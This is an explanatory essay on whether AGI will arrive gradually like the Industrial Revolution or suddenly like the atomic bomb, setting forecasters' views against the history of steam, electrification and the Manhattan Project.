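# Will AGI Arrive Like the Industrial Revolution or Like the Atomic Bomb?

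## The two comparisons and the questions they answer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people can. People who expect AGI to transform the world disagree about how it will do so, and they often argue by comparing it to either the Industrial Revolution or the atomic bomb. The Industrial Revolution was a long process in which many inventions and institutions depended on one another. The atomic bomb was a single invention that arrived suddenly and gave its first owner great power.

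Tamay Besiroglu compared AI to the Industrial Revolution in an April 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *AGI is still 30 years away*. Besiroglu co-founded the AI company Mechanize after working on forecasts at the research group Epoch AI. He told Patel that he finds little use in the idea of an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. He said it is "kind of like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion". Mechanical power rose steeply, but farming, transport, law and finance also changed in the same period, and people moved into cities. Besiroglu thinks these changes may have mattered as much as the engines. He expects very smart AI systems to be one factor among many in the same way.

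Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a hedge fund that invests in AI, had compared AGI to the atomic bomb a year earlier. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he called it insane to suppose that the US government would let a San Francisco startup develop superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. He wrote, "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise." He predicted that the government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and that a lead of months could decide a war. Fortune (2025) compared his aim to that of the "Long Telegram", in which the American diplomat George Kennan tried to alert US leaders to the Soviet threat.

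Aschenbrenner's nuclear comparison has two stages, which isn't clear from his line about Uber. In an earlier chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he points out that the single bomb dropped on Hiroshima did roughly what hundreds of bombers had done to Tokyo, and that the hydrogen bomb, seven years later, had a thousand times the yield. He compares AGI to the atomic bomb and superintelligence to the hydrogen bomb, so the bigger change comes with superintelligence, which he thinks could follow AGI in less than a year.

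### Terms

Definitions of AGI vary, and the choice of definition settles part of the dispute before any evidence is considered. In 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that this describes the state of the world and not a property of an AI system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people allow it to run large experiments on patients. Under such a definition, AGI cannot arrive until hospitals, firms and regulators have adapted to it, so its arrival will almost certainly look gradual. If AGI is instead defined by test scores, a system can qualify on the day of its release and change very little outside the laboratory.

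A forecast date also depends on how strict the criterion is. When Patel asked when AI could replace a remote worker, Besiroglu's co-founder Ege Erdil said around 2045, and added that he meant everything such a worker does. Besiroglu put it somewhat sooner, by five years or perhaps 20%. Someone with the same view of the technology could name a much earlier date if AI had to do only most remote tasks.

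A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions, as steam and electricity did. A complementary innovation is an invention, skill or organisational change that another invention needs in order to be of much use. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first use to ordinary use across firms, households and countries. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, distinguishes diffusion from invention (new AI methods, such as large language models) and from innovation (products built on those methods).

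A discontinuity is a jump in which some measure gains as much as it would have in many years at the earlier rate. A decisive strategic advantage is technological and military superiority great enough to let its holder dominate everyone else.

### Five questions

Asking whether AGI will be "like" the Industrial Revolution or the bomb runs together several questions that a person can answer separately:

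- Do abilities arrive together or in pieces? Someone reasoning from the bomb expects a threshold, with little on one side of it and everything on the other. Someone reasoning from industrialization expects AI to master one kind of work after another, with years in between.
- Does AI progress feed on itself? In a chain reaction each event causes more than one further event of the same kind, so the process grows by itself. AI systems that do AI research might set off something similar, or shortages of computing power and real-world data might damp it.
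- How fast does the economy change? This depends on diffusion and complementary innovation as well as on what AI can do. Economists and forecasters use "explosive growth" for world output growing at roughly ten times its recent rate, about 30% a year, at which output doubles in under three years.
- How long does a lead last, and what is it worth? A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. Six months means little if the runner-up can do nearly all the same things, and a great deal if six months is enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage.
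- Can power concentrate without a decisive invention? The United States gained power from the bomb because nobody else had one. A government might also gain power from a technology that everybody has, if that technology multiplies the money, authority or force the government already holds.

Electricity shows how the two questions can have different answers. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan described factories that ran on one large steam engine, with gears and belts carrying its power through the building. When electricity came, owners replaced the engine with an electric generator and kept the rest, but the results disappointed them. The gains came after they realised they could send power wherever they needed it and rearranged the whole floor around the assembly line, which also meant new ways of training and hiring workers and new labour laws.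 These changes took 40 years, and they would still have taken most of that time if an inventor had produced a perfect electric motor overnight. So evidence that AI abilities are arriving suddenly does not by itself show that the economy will change suddenly.

Narayanan draws a similar distinction within AI. He treats self-improvement, humanlike ability, the capacity to do economically valuable work, and superintelligence as separate dimensions of progress, none of which implies another. For example, people associate superintelligence with curing cancer, but a new treatment may need clinical trials with thousands of patients over 10 to 15 years, and an AI system does not shorten those trials by redesigning its own software.

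Narayanan and Kapoor raise an objection to splitting the comparison up like this. In a guide to their views, published in AI as Normal Technology in September 2025, they warn that anyone who mixes their outlook with that of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which rapid self-improvement leads to superintelligence, risks an inconsistent hodgepodge. The two outlooks, they argue, rest on different accounts of how technology affects society. This is a fair warning against careless mixing, because the five questions do interact. For example, if AI research sped up enormously, a lead of a few months would contain far more progress and so might be worth far more. But they also allow in the same guide that a reader could accept their case about the economy while doubting their case about safety, since the two sets of arguments barely overlap.

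Some writers use both comparisons. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Masoud Makrehchi (2025) compares AI to nuclear technology because its risks are global and may be irreversible, and to the Industrial Revolution because of its effects on work and productivity. He also notes that fission needs rare materials and complex plants, whereas an AI model costs little to copy and distribute once its developer releases the trained parameters.

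### Who holds what

The table sets out five positions in brief.

| | Abilities | Self-improvement | Economy | Leads and power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Steady gains, no threshold that matters in itself | Possible, but obstacles outside the AI system remain | Transformation over decades | Leads erode quickly; putting AI to use matters more than inventing it |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | One large ability every three years or so; all remote work around 2045 or somewhat earlier | No intelligence explosion | Explosive growth once AI can do the work | Little weight on any single invention |
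| Aschenbrenner | AI matches the best AI researchers by about the end of 2027 | A decade of progress in a year or less | An "industrial explosion" soon after superintelligence | A lead of months may be decisive; the state takes charge |
| Yudkowsky | Methods that work in mathematics extend to anything testable | Likely, since AI research is testable | Growth is not his concern; extinction is | Extinction would spare neither leader nor rival |
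| Patel | Language models may already supply the main missing piece | A danger to keep at a pace humans can monitor | AI makes up 99% of the workforce within 20 years | Many competing developers, yet AI favours surveillance and control |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, made a nuclear comparison in November 2026, after the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He likened the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Weapons need about 90%, so the stockpile is not yet deadly, but the same production line might enrich uranium further. The comparison is to a process already running rather than to a bomb, and it emphasizes how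 little warning there may be before the product becomes dangerous. The newsletter Understanding AI, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, took this reading seriously but also offered another. Perhaps the ability behind the proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and AI models that can solve the hardest problems in those fields will still struggle to plan a wedding.

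Knowing that someone prefers the Industrial Revolution comparison to the bomb reveals very little about how fast they expect the world to change. The top two rows of the table both belong to the industrial camp, but their forecasts are very different. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged below 3%, and was remarkable because it continued for decades. They expect AI to work through the economy at a similarly human pace. The subtitle of Patel's interview with Erdil and Besiroglu has the economy doubling every year once AGI arrives, whereas at 3% a year, doubling takes more than 23 years. Both pairs assume that a technology needs many complementary changes around it. Narayanan and Kapoor think those changes will continue to limit speed, because people and institutions have to make them. Erdil and Besiroglu think they are the reason AGI is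 late, and expect growth to take off when enough of them are in place.

Narayanan has also made his position conditional. The September 2025 guide presented the framework as holding even if AI began to improve itself. In the 2026 keynote, he defended it as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and gave self-improvement as an example of what could cause one. He still doubts that it would put everyone out of work, but the condition makes the second of the five questions more important to his position than before. The argument over their framework has spread well beyond specialists. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) treated whether AI is "normal" as the question underlying the whole debate.

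### When an analogy is a good argument

Arguing from analogy means predicting that an outcome in a known case will recur in a new one. The argument is good when the two cases share the feature that produced the outcome. Other similarities don't strengthen it. For example, nuclear physics and AI both began with small groups of researchers, some of whom later became alarmed at their own work. These similarities don't explain why the bomb gave the United States an advantage in 1945, so they are no reason to expect that AGI will give its first owner one.

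Patel applies a test of this kind in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), which he wrote during the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. He was answering the analyst Ben Thompson, who had argued that the US government would have every incentive to destroy a private company that built nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the military. Patel gives two reasons why this argument does not apply to Anthropic. The first is that a nuclear bomb does one thing, while AI has thousands of uses and is closer to industrialization. No free society, he argues, let its government requisition every factory because some factories could make weapons. The second is that the government could buy from Anthropic's competitors instead.

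The objection about many uses is the weaker of the two, because Aschenbrenner had already replied to it. He wrote that nuclear technology had civilian uses as well, and that Boeing built bombers for the military before it used the same technology in the 707 airliner. He claims that military uses will dominate at first. The objection about competitors is harder to answer, because in Thompson's example the government acts because only one company controls the weapon. Patel accepts that if only one organisation could build such systems, and its lead were insurmountable, it should not be a private company. So his disagreement with Aschenbrenner is largely about how many developers will be near the frontier, a question of fact that neither can settle by arguing about what happened in 1945.

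Narayanan and Kapoor go further and call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI. When the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, reached its goal, the success was unmistakable and had immediate effects. They argue that neither will be true of AGI. They cite the reaction to o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025, which some prominent commentators called a kind of AGI and others saw as a marginal improvement.

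Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because people had to redesign the work, retrain the workers and change the law. The industrial comparison supports a forecast of decades for AI only to the extent that people will still have to do those things, and at human speed. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, published in the newsletter oliviahelens, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. On this view, the effects could be gradual at first and still become unlike those of any earlier technology.

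The industrial comparison looks weakest on employment. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an Effective Altruism Forum contributor asks what human brains will do once machine brains take over from them. When engines replaced muscle, people could move to work that needed thought, but AGI in the sense used here can do nearly all of that work too. The Industrial Revolution might still be a sound guide to how long the change takes, but it gives much less reason to expect that displaced workers will find other work.

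## How the Industrial Revolution grew out of many inventions

The industrial comparison depends on the claim that Britain industrialized through many interdependent inventions and institutions rather than through one machine. Steam power is a good test of this claim because people credit the steam engine with the Industrial Revolution more often than any other invention, and economic historians have measured how much it contributed and when.

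### From Newcomen's pump to the railways

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, built an engine that pumped water out of a coal mine near Dudley, in the English Midlands. It filled a cylinder with steam, then sprayed in cold water. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, so outside air pressure pushed the piston down. Every stroke cooled the cylinder, and the engine wasted a lot of steam reheating it. This mattered little at a coal mine, where fuel was cheap and flooding was expensive, but it ruled out most other uses.

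In 1769 James Watt, an instrument maker in Glasgow, patented a way to keep a steam engine's cylinder hot by condensing the steam in a separate vessel. But he could not get a large cylinder round enough to stop steam leaking past the piston until the mid-1770s, when the ironmaster John Wilkinson, who also bored cannon, built a more accurate boring machine. Watt also needed money, which the Birmingham manufacturer Matthew Boulton provided. In 1775 Parliament extended the patent to 1800, which gave them time to earn the money back. Their first commercial engines started work in 1776, seven years after the patent.

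Watt's engines used steam at low pressure. High-pressure steam could do the same work with much less coal, but Watt thought it dangerous, and few people pursued it until his patent ran out. In 1804 Richard Trevithick ran a high-pressure locomotive at an ironworks in South Wales, where its weight broke the cast-iron rails. Arthur Woolf built high-pressure engines for the tin mines of Cornwall, where coal was very expensive. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts explains in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003) that textile mills could not use such engines profitably until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s. Engineers put far more effort into high pressure after 1850, once they understood from the theory of heat why it worked. A job that took 30 pounds of coal with a Newcomen engine took 12.5 with Watt's, 5 with the high-pressure engines of the mid-19th century and 2 with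 those of the early 20th.

The first major railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. By the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track, and by 1855 the railways' capital was worth 30% of a year's national output. No engineer could have brought about this growth alone. A railway company normally needed its own Act of Parliament, which let it buy land from unwilling owners, and it needed thousands of shareholders. Trains could become heavier and run faster and closer together only as other people improved the track, brakes and signals. Total train mileage more than tripled between the early 1850s and the mid-1870s, although the main routes already existed at the start of that period.

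Factories also needed workers who lived nearby, but a water mill had to stand beside a suitable river, often far from any town. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg, in *A General Purpose Technology at Work*, study how the Corliss steam engine, a later American design, freed factories from riverside sites and so helped industry and cities grow together. The order was partly reversed in Britain, where Birmingham and Manchester had grown large with the help of canals before the railways reached them.

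Steam power took a long time to spread. In 1760 British steam engines supplied about 5,000 horsepower, compared with 70,000 from water. Steam did not match water until 1830, when each supplied 160,000 horsepower and steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. By 1870 steam supplied nine times as much power as water, but Crafts notes that mining and cotton still used almost half of the steam power. Farming and services other than transport had barely adopted steam.

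### How much steam added to growth

Economists estimate what a technology contributed by growth accounting. They divide the growth of output into a part that comes from more capital, a part that comes from more labour, and a remainder called total factor productivity, which is the growth that extra capital and labour can't explain. For a single technology, the contribution to the growth of output per worker is roughly:

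(its equipment's share of national income × growth of that equipment per worker) + (its sector's share of national output × efficiency gain in that sector)

The calculation uses income shares because, in a competitive market, the owner of a machine earns about as much as the machine adds to output. If railways earn 2% of national income, then 10% more railways should raise output by about 0.2%.

The railways of 1850–70 show how the sum works. Their profits were 2.1% of national income and railway capital per worker grew 5.9% a year, which gives 0.12 percentage points. Their output was 4% of the national total and their efficiency rose 3.5% a year, which gives another 0.14. So railways added 0.26 points a year to the growth of output per worker. Crafts made similar estimates for railways and for stationary engines over 150 years:

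| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

*Percentage points a year added to the growth of British output per worker.*

At the rate of 1800–1830, steam would have taken 50 years to make the average worker 1% more productive. Its contribution to productivity growth peaked about a century after Watt's patent, long after what is usually called the Industrial Revolution. Even then it was smaller than the contribution of information technology in the United States in 1974–90, which was 0.68 percentage points a year by the same method. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality and nobody has done the same for steam engines, but Crafts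 thinks the adjustment explains only part of it.

These small numbers fit a wider change in historians' view of the period. In the early 1980s, the standard estimate was that total factor productivity grew 1.3% a year between 1801 and 1830, which looked like an economy taking off. Crafts and another economic historian, Knick Harley, argued that this was much too high. The estimate relied on work from 1962 that overstated output growth because it corrected for inflation with an unsuitable price index. In *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2019) puts the figure at 0.19%. He reports that Stephen Broadberry and colleagues have since made new estimates from the output of each part of the economy, which broadly confirm the revision and make growth in those decades slightly slower. Technology advanced dramatically in this period, but only in a small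 part of the economy.

*The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* points out that the revision hardly changed estimates of the British economy's size in the mid-19th century. If growth was slower but the economy reached the same size, Britain must have been richer at the start than people used to think. In *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, Crafts reports that it was also more industrial by the mid-18th century than earlier work had assumed. However, Crafts considers the figures for hours worked "not very reliable", and one alternative series would imply that output per hour fell between 1760 and 1800.

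Growth accounting also leaves out the benefits that other industries got from steam without paying for them. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850, because inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power, such as water. After 1850 they may have been large, as better engines let factories cluster together and steamships cut the cost of trade. Counting them would make steam's effect look bigger but also later.

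The method also doesn't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam. A technology can earn a small share of income and still be indispensable. Steam was not yet indispensable in 1830, since water still supplied half of the power and many mills could have used more of it. It became so only after almost two centuries of work on boilers, valves, rails and much else. By 1907 steam supplied more than 50 times as much power as water, and Britain didn't have enough rivers to replace it.

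### Why a huge improvement in one thing yields little

The cotton industry could produce only as much cloth as its slowest step allowed, so speeding up one step left another unable to keep up. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster, and they began to run short of yarn. Inventors then mechanized spinning in the 1760s and 1770s, and yarn became so plentiful that there were too few weavers to use it, which gave other inventors a reason to work on a power loom.

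Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. If the elasticity is above one, a firm can get by with plenty of one input and very little of the other. If it is below one, the inputs are complements and a shortage of either holds back the whole. Suppose that output depends on two equally weighted tasks, which people perform in amounts x and y, and that the elasticity is one half. Output is then:

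1 / (0.5/x + 0.5/y)

This is also the formula for average speed on a journey with two halves of equal distance. Someone who covers the first half ten times faster but still walks the second less than doubles their average speed. Similarly, when x and y are both 1, output is 1. If y stays at 1, raising x to 10 increases output only to 1.82, and raising x to 100 increases it to 1.98. However large x becomes, output stays below 2.

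Improving the neglected task now raises output substantially. When x is already 10, doubling y lifts output from 1.82 to 3.33, a bigger gain than the whole tenfold rise in x produced. An invention can therefore look disappointing for decades and then seem to take off when somebody improves another technology it depends on. Watt's engine was in roughly this position before better boilers and railways arrived.

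The same formula works for any number of tasks. If 90% of them become free and people do no more of the remaining 10% than before, output rises at most tenfold. But if everyone who used to do the other tasks could move into the remaining 10% and do it equally well, people would do ten times as much of it, and output would rise a hundredfold. Britain gained a lot this way as people left farms for factories. Some tasks, however, such as long clinical trials, don't go faster when more people work on them.

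The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) apply a version of this formula to American growth in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, where they call the scarce tasks "weak links". They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity in the private business sector up to 2023 would not have happened. On these figures, most of the benefit came from extending machines to more tasks rather than from making them better at tasks they already did. The exact number deserves caution because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

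Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example of a weak link. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will not speed up much until the vast majority of such links are gone. The formula doesn't imply that growth must stay slow, though, because the ceiling rises every time a machine takes over another task. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts the work of Jones and Tonetti with a model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. So complementarity explains why one improvement yields little, but we can learn only from cases how long an economy has to wait for the others.

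### The electric motor

The case economists cite most often is the electrified factory, which Narayanan used in his keynote. The economist Paul David made it famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He was trying to explain why measured productivity grew slowly while computers spread through American business, and he pointed out that electricity had gone through a similar phase. Thomas Edison's light bulb dates from 1879, but only 3% of homes had electric lighting by the end of the century, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Factories were also slow to adopt electricity, and in 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American manufacturing.

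*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) is the source of much of the evidence on factories. In a steam-powered factory, the engine drove the machines through iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, which turned all day even if only a few machines were in use. When the engine broke down, everybody stopped work.

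Factory owners began using electric motors in about 1883, and they went through three arrangements:

- Line shaft drive: this was the simple swap that Narayanan described, with the old shafts and belts left in place. At a mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms in this way.
- Group drive: several smaller motors each turned a short shaft for a group of machines. Owners could now shut down one department without stopping the others, and they typically saved 20 to 25% of their coal.
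- Unit drive: every machine had its own motor, and the shafts disappeared.

Factories saved little money on coal. Devine reports that fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so halving it would have saved at most 1.5% of those costs. The large gains came from rearranging the building. Without shafts, managers could put machines in the order the work passed through them and use overhead cranes anywhere. They could also put up lighter buildings, because the roof no longer had to carry tons of iron. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor, summarized reports from manufacturers who often got 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers.

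These gains were public knowledge in 1901, so ignorance can't be the main reason most factories took another 20 years. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) gives several others. It did not pay owners to tear down factories that still worked. Electricity from power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914, when regional utilities had built large plants and connected their networks, which also required a change in who regulated them. Electricity's share of factory power rose from 25% in 1909 to just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

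The effect on productivity was large when it came. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. This faster growth came around 40 years after the first commercial power stations. By the same reckoning, Crafts estimates that the effect of steam came about 80 years after Watt's engine.

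The delay need not always be 40 years. David and Wright argue that the surge also depended on the labour market. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than ten years before. This gave employers a strong reason to hire more carefully, keep workers longer and get more out of them, which suited the new factories. The 1920s were also a good time to invest. If these conditions had come together in 1905, the gains might have come sooner.

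New firms did not have to wait for old buildings to wear out. The Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut in 1897 with workshops in six separate wings, a layout that would have been very awkward with shafts and belts. So the delay depends partly on how much of an economy consists of new businesses that can design themselves around the technology. There is some evidence that delays have become shorter. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Niall Kishtainy (2025) notes that information technology raised productivity much faster than steam had, and suggests that the same may be true of AI. But steam, electricity and computers are only three cases, and they differ in many other ways.

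### Was there one great invention after all?

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2025, gives single inventions more credit. In *The Lever of Riches* (1990) he distinguishes macroinventions, which are radically new ideas without clear precedent, from microinventions, which are small steps that improve and adapt an existing technique. He doubts that small steps are enough, because work on an old technique eventually brings diminishing returns, and improving waterwheels would never have produced a steam engine.

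Fuel use can be read as evidence against this view. Watt's engine used 2.4 times less coal than Newcomen's for the same work. Improvements over the next 130 years, most of them much less famous, cut coal use by a further factor of six, so on this measure they did more than Watt's. But fuel use can only be compared between engines, so the measure leaves out Newcomen's contribution of an engine to improve. Mokyr regards the two kinds of invention as complements, so his view conflicts less with the "many inventions" reading than it first appears. The two views differ on whether great ideas or the means to use them were scarcer. For steam, at least, the great idea existed in 1712, and the growth came after 1830.

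Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued for years against sudden AI takeoffs. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that most innovation consists of many little things, and that big insights usually need a lot of matching small ones before they work. He gave the example of the best locomotive at any given time since about 1800. Locomotives didn't improve perfectly smoothly, but the biggest jumps make up only a small part of the total improvement.

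Yet Hanson has also conceded that, in a sense, the rise of humans, the spread of farming and the growth of industry each probably came from a single underlying innovation. For industry, a plausible candidate is something Mokyr stressed in his later work and called the Industrial Enlightenment: the habit of studying nature and the crafts systematically, publishing the results and using them to improve production. This new way of making inventions could lie behind steam, cotton machinery and chemistry alike. The steam engine itself can hardly have been the underlying innovation, because it added so little before 1830.

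If that is right, the industrial comparison gives less support to those who expect slow change. Kishtainy thinks AI is probably a new method of invention too, which would make it more like the Industrial Enlightenment than Watt's engine. Unlike a steam engine, which could not design its own boiler, AI might supply some of its own complements. But people using the earlier method still had to work out the boilers, the rails and the company law one at a time, which took Britain more than a century.

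Hanson adds that these were the three biggest innovations in human history, and that each time large parts of the existing world sped up together, rather than one small part racing ahead and destroying the rest. The history of steam power partly supports him. In the United States, steam overtook water power in the 1860s, about 30 years later than in Britain, and the annual cost of a horsepower fell by just over 80% between the 1820s and the 1890s, much as it did in Lancashire. American factory owners got most of the benefit of an invention they had not made. But 30 years is a long lag, and three transitions are too few to establish a rule about the next one.

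## How sudden the atomic bomb was

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom. Six and a half years later, on July 16, 1945, the United States tested the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert. With it, one aircraft could destroy a city. James Watt took slightly longer to get from his patent to his first commercial engines. The bomb was an enormous jump by some measures but no clear improvement by others, and the reasons for the jump may not apply to AI.

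### From fission to a bomb programme

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of such a chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain it. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all saw the possibility within about a week of the news of fission. By the end of April 1939, the New York Times had published an article about fission explosions, and Germany had started a secret project. Physicists had therefore been thinking about the bomb for six years when it surprised the public in 1945.

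There seemed to be good reasons why an atomic bomb would not work. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, which splits easily. The other 99.3% is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting, so a chain reaction in natural uranium needs slow neutrons. In the secret *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (March 1940), Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, explained that each step of a slow-neutron reaction takes about a ten-thousandth of a second, so the heat would burst the bomb before many atoms had split. Such a bomb would release about as much energy as an ordinary explosive.

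But Frisch and Peierls also saw that pure uranium-235 would react with fast neutrons, in steps of less than three billionths of a second. They calculated that a sphere of 600 grams would be just large enough to sustain the reaction, and suggested about a kilogram for a bomb. These figures were far too low, as the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. But they were right that the energy would rise much faster than the mass. By their estimate, a 5-kilogram bomb would match several thousand tons of dynamite and be about 500 times as powerful as a 1-kilogram bomb. In a summary for non-physicists, they warned that the blast would probably cover the centre of a big city.

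A British committee took up the idea, and its 1941 report significantly influenced the American programme, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. But Ord recounts that Lyman Briggs, who ran the American committee, filed the British findings away without showing them to the scientists, who had considered only slow neutrons for two years. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. The American government made a major commitment only in September 1942, and then spent more than 100 times as much in three years as it had in the previous three. So the bomb's quick arrival owed much to a political decision that could easily have come later.

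### How a chain reaction grows

Physicists describe a chain reaction by its multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another. If a reaction starts with N neutrons, then after n generations it has:

N × kⁿ

When k is 0.9, 1,000 neutrons become 900, then 810, and the reaction dies out. When k is 1, it continues at the same level, and when k is above 1, it grows.

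Fermi's team first achieved a k above 1 on December 2, 1942, in a squash court at the University of Chicago. They had stacked graphite bricks and lumps of uranium into a "pile", with strips of cadmium in it to absorb neutrons. The physicist Henry Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the project, reports that k was about 1.0006 with all the absorbers removed. That means 1,000 neutrons became 1,000.6 in the next generation. The number of generations it takes to double is:

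ln 2 / ln k = 0.6931 / 0.0006 ≈ 1,156

The reaction was also slow because a small percentage of the neutrons from fission come out late, and with k so close to 1, it could not grow without them. In Smyth's example, the intensity took about four hours to double when the last cadmium strip was one centimetre beyond the critical position. The pile produced half a watt that day.

A bomb works on the same principle but doubles far faster. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2⁸¹ atoms, so a reaction that starts with one neutron and doubles 81 times could split them all. At the speed Frisch and Peierls calculated, 81 doublings would take less than a quarter of a millionth of a second, and half of the atoms would split in the last doubling. If each doubling took four hours, all 81 would take almost two weeks. A k above 1 means that a reaction will grow, but how fast it grows depends on how far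 k is above 1 and how long each generation lasts. Both factors would also matter if self-improving AI set off a chain reaction.

Fermi's team could also tell that the pile was approaching the threshold. When k is below 1, each stray neutron starts a chain that dies out after an average of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, counting the first. That is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. The team measured the pile's activity as it grew and used the trend to predict which layer of bricks would make it critical. This prediction was useful because the pile needed only three quarters of the height that the most cautious earlier estimates had called for.

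### What the money bought

A working chain reaction was still a long way from a bomb. The United States had to produce uranium-235 or plutonium, an artificial element that also splits easily, and this used up most of the budget of the Manhattan Project. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the following costs up to the end of 1945:

| | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
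| Oak Ridge (mainly uranium enrichment) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium production) | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |

The first four rows, which cover the factories and materials, make up 90% of the total. The workforce was divided just as unevenly. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, but the historian Alex Wellerstein, in The Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013), says Los Alamos had a couple of thousand at most.

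Uranium enrichment was so expensive because uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically identical and differ only slightly in weight. No single method was good enough, so the project tried several. One plant pumped uranium gas through porous barriers, which lighter atoms pass through a little more easily, and another separated the atoms with magnets. Late in the war the engineers found that each method worked best at a different stage of enrichment, so they ran the methods in sequence.

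Plutonium was much cheaper to produce than weapons-grade uranium but harder to explode. A uranium bomb could simply fire one piece of uranium at another down a gun barrel. Plutonium from a reactor contains an impurity that starts the reaction too early, so this method would have produced only a weak explosion. The scientists at Los Alamos had to surround the plutonium with explosives that squeezed it evenly from all sides. Ord thinks they would probably not have managed this in time without three particular experts. He distinguishes "insight", which a few very talented people supply, from "grind", which takes money and labour. Scientific work was only 8% of the cost, but it was more important than its share of the budget because no government could have trained many more elite physicists before the war ended.

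The bomb therefore needed complementary innovations, as steam power did. One it lacked was a good centrifuge. The wartime teams gave up on centrifuges, but after the war small teams got them working with fairly minor changes, and the centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods.

Unlike with steam, one organisation bought nearly all the bomb's complements at once. Britain's mill owners, railway companies and boilermakers each needed their own reasons to invest. The US government paid for rival methods in parallel, and even in 1944, the most expensive year, this cost only about 0.4% of national output. The government also had to change little outside the project before it could use the bomb. The air force modified 46 B-29 bombers and trained crews for $76 million, whereas factories had to reorganise their work before they got much out of electricity. A technology with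 many complements need not arrive slowly if a single buyer can pay for them all and nobody else has to change much to use the result.

### Was it a 7,000-year jump or no jump at all?

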